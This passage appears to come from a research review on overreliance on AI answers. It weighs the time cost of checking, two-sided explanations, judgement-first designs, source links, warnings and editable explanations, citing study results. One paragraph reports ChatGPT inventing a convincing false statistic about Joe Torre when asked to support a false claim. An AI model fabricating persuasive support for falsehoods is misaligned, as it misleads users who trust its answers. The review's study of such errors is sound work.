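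| Count the rows by hand | 60 s | 100% | 10% |
| Read the restatement | 10 s | 80% | 2.1% |

If 5% of answers are wrong, reading the one-sentence restatement is worth the time, but recounting the rows is not. Reading saves more time on larger tables, because a recount takes longer while the restatement stays the same length. It saves less when the procedure is longer. People often needed several minutes to check a browser agent's run, even with a summary or checklist.

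The calculation assumes that the restatement is true. This assumption is safer when fixed rules generate the restatement than when a language model writes it freely. If the restatement is false, d is zero, and the user would have to read the code or recount the rows to find the error, which removes the saving.

Making checking easier also doesn't guarantee that people will check. In the Kim study, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, although each was one click away.

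### Remedies and what they cost

Showing the case against an answer reduces overreliance, but it can also make people doubt right answers. In the fact-checking study, showing arguments on both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% where the ordinary explanation was wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. At those rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if more than 40% of the ordinary explanations are wrong. With ChatGPT's error rate of 22%, people would make about six fewer correct judgements in every hundred. That loss could be acceptable where a missed error is especially harmful. It also isn't inevitable. In the entrance-exam study, people who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than those who saw no explanation.

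Language models can also invent a convincing case for a false claim. When asked to support one about the baseball manager Joe Torre, ChatGPT stated that he ranked third in career wins, but he ranked fifth. An alternative drawn from the data would be harder to fake. For example, a spreadsheet could show how many games New Orleans hosted beside how many its team won. None of these studies tested that design.

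Another remedy is to ask for the user's own judgement first. The Eurovision participants gave theirs first and rarely followed wrong advice, but they also followed right advice only 11% of the time when their first choice was wrong. Spillner and colleagues suggest that committing to an answer may have made people reluctant to change it. The study had no group that saw the predictions first, so it couldn't test this. For a spreadsheet question, users would also have to do the calculation by hand, which defeats the purpose of asking an AI. It would be quicker to ask them, before showing the steps, which column they expect the answer to depend on.

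In the Kim study, links to real, relevant sources best balanced reducing agreement with wrong answers, which fell by ten percentage points, and increasing agreement with right ones, which rose by six, when no explanation was shown. People spent 1.39 minutes on a wrong answer with sources and 0.89 minutes without them. Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up from 68% to 77%. For the X-rays, text alone led to extra errors when the AI was wrong. Combining the text with a map avoided those extra errors and took no longer to read.

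General warnings seem less useful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on false AI statements, describes an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about research papers, reports that withholding the direct answer or marking uncertain words can reduce overreliance, but these methods often take more time.

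Letting people correct the explanation may work better, and is the remedy closest to an editable restatement. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studied AI systems that first detect named features and then base a prediction on them. Mistakes in the displayed features made people more likely to reject correct predictions. When people could correct the features themselves, these mistakes had almost no effect on people's accuracy. The analysis was exploratory and the evidence is modest (p = 0.042), but it suggests that people who can fix a mistaken feature are less likely to reject a correct prediction because of it.
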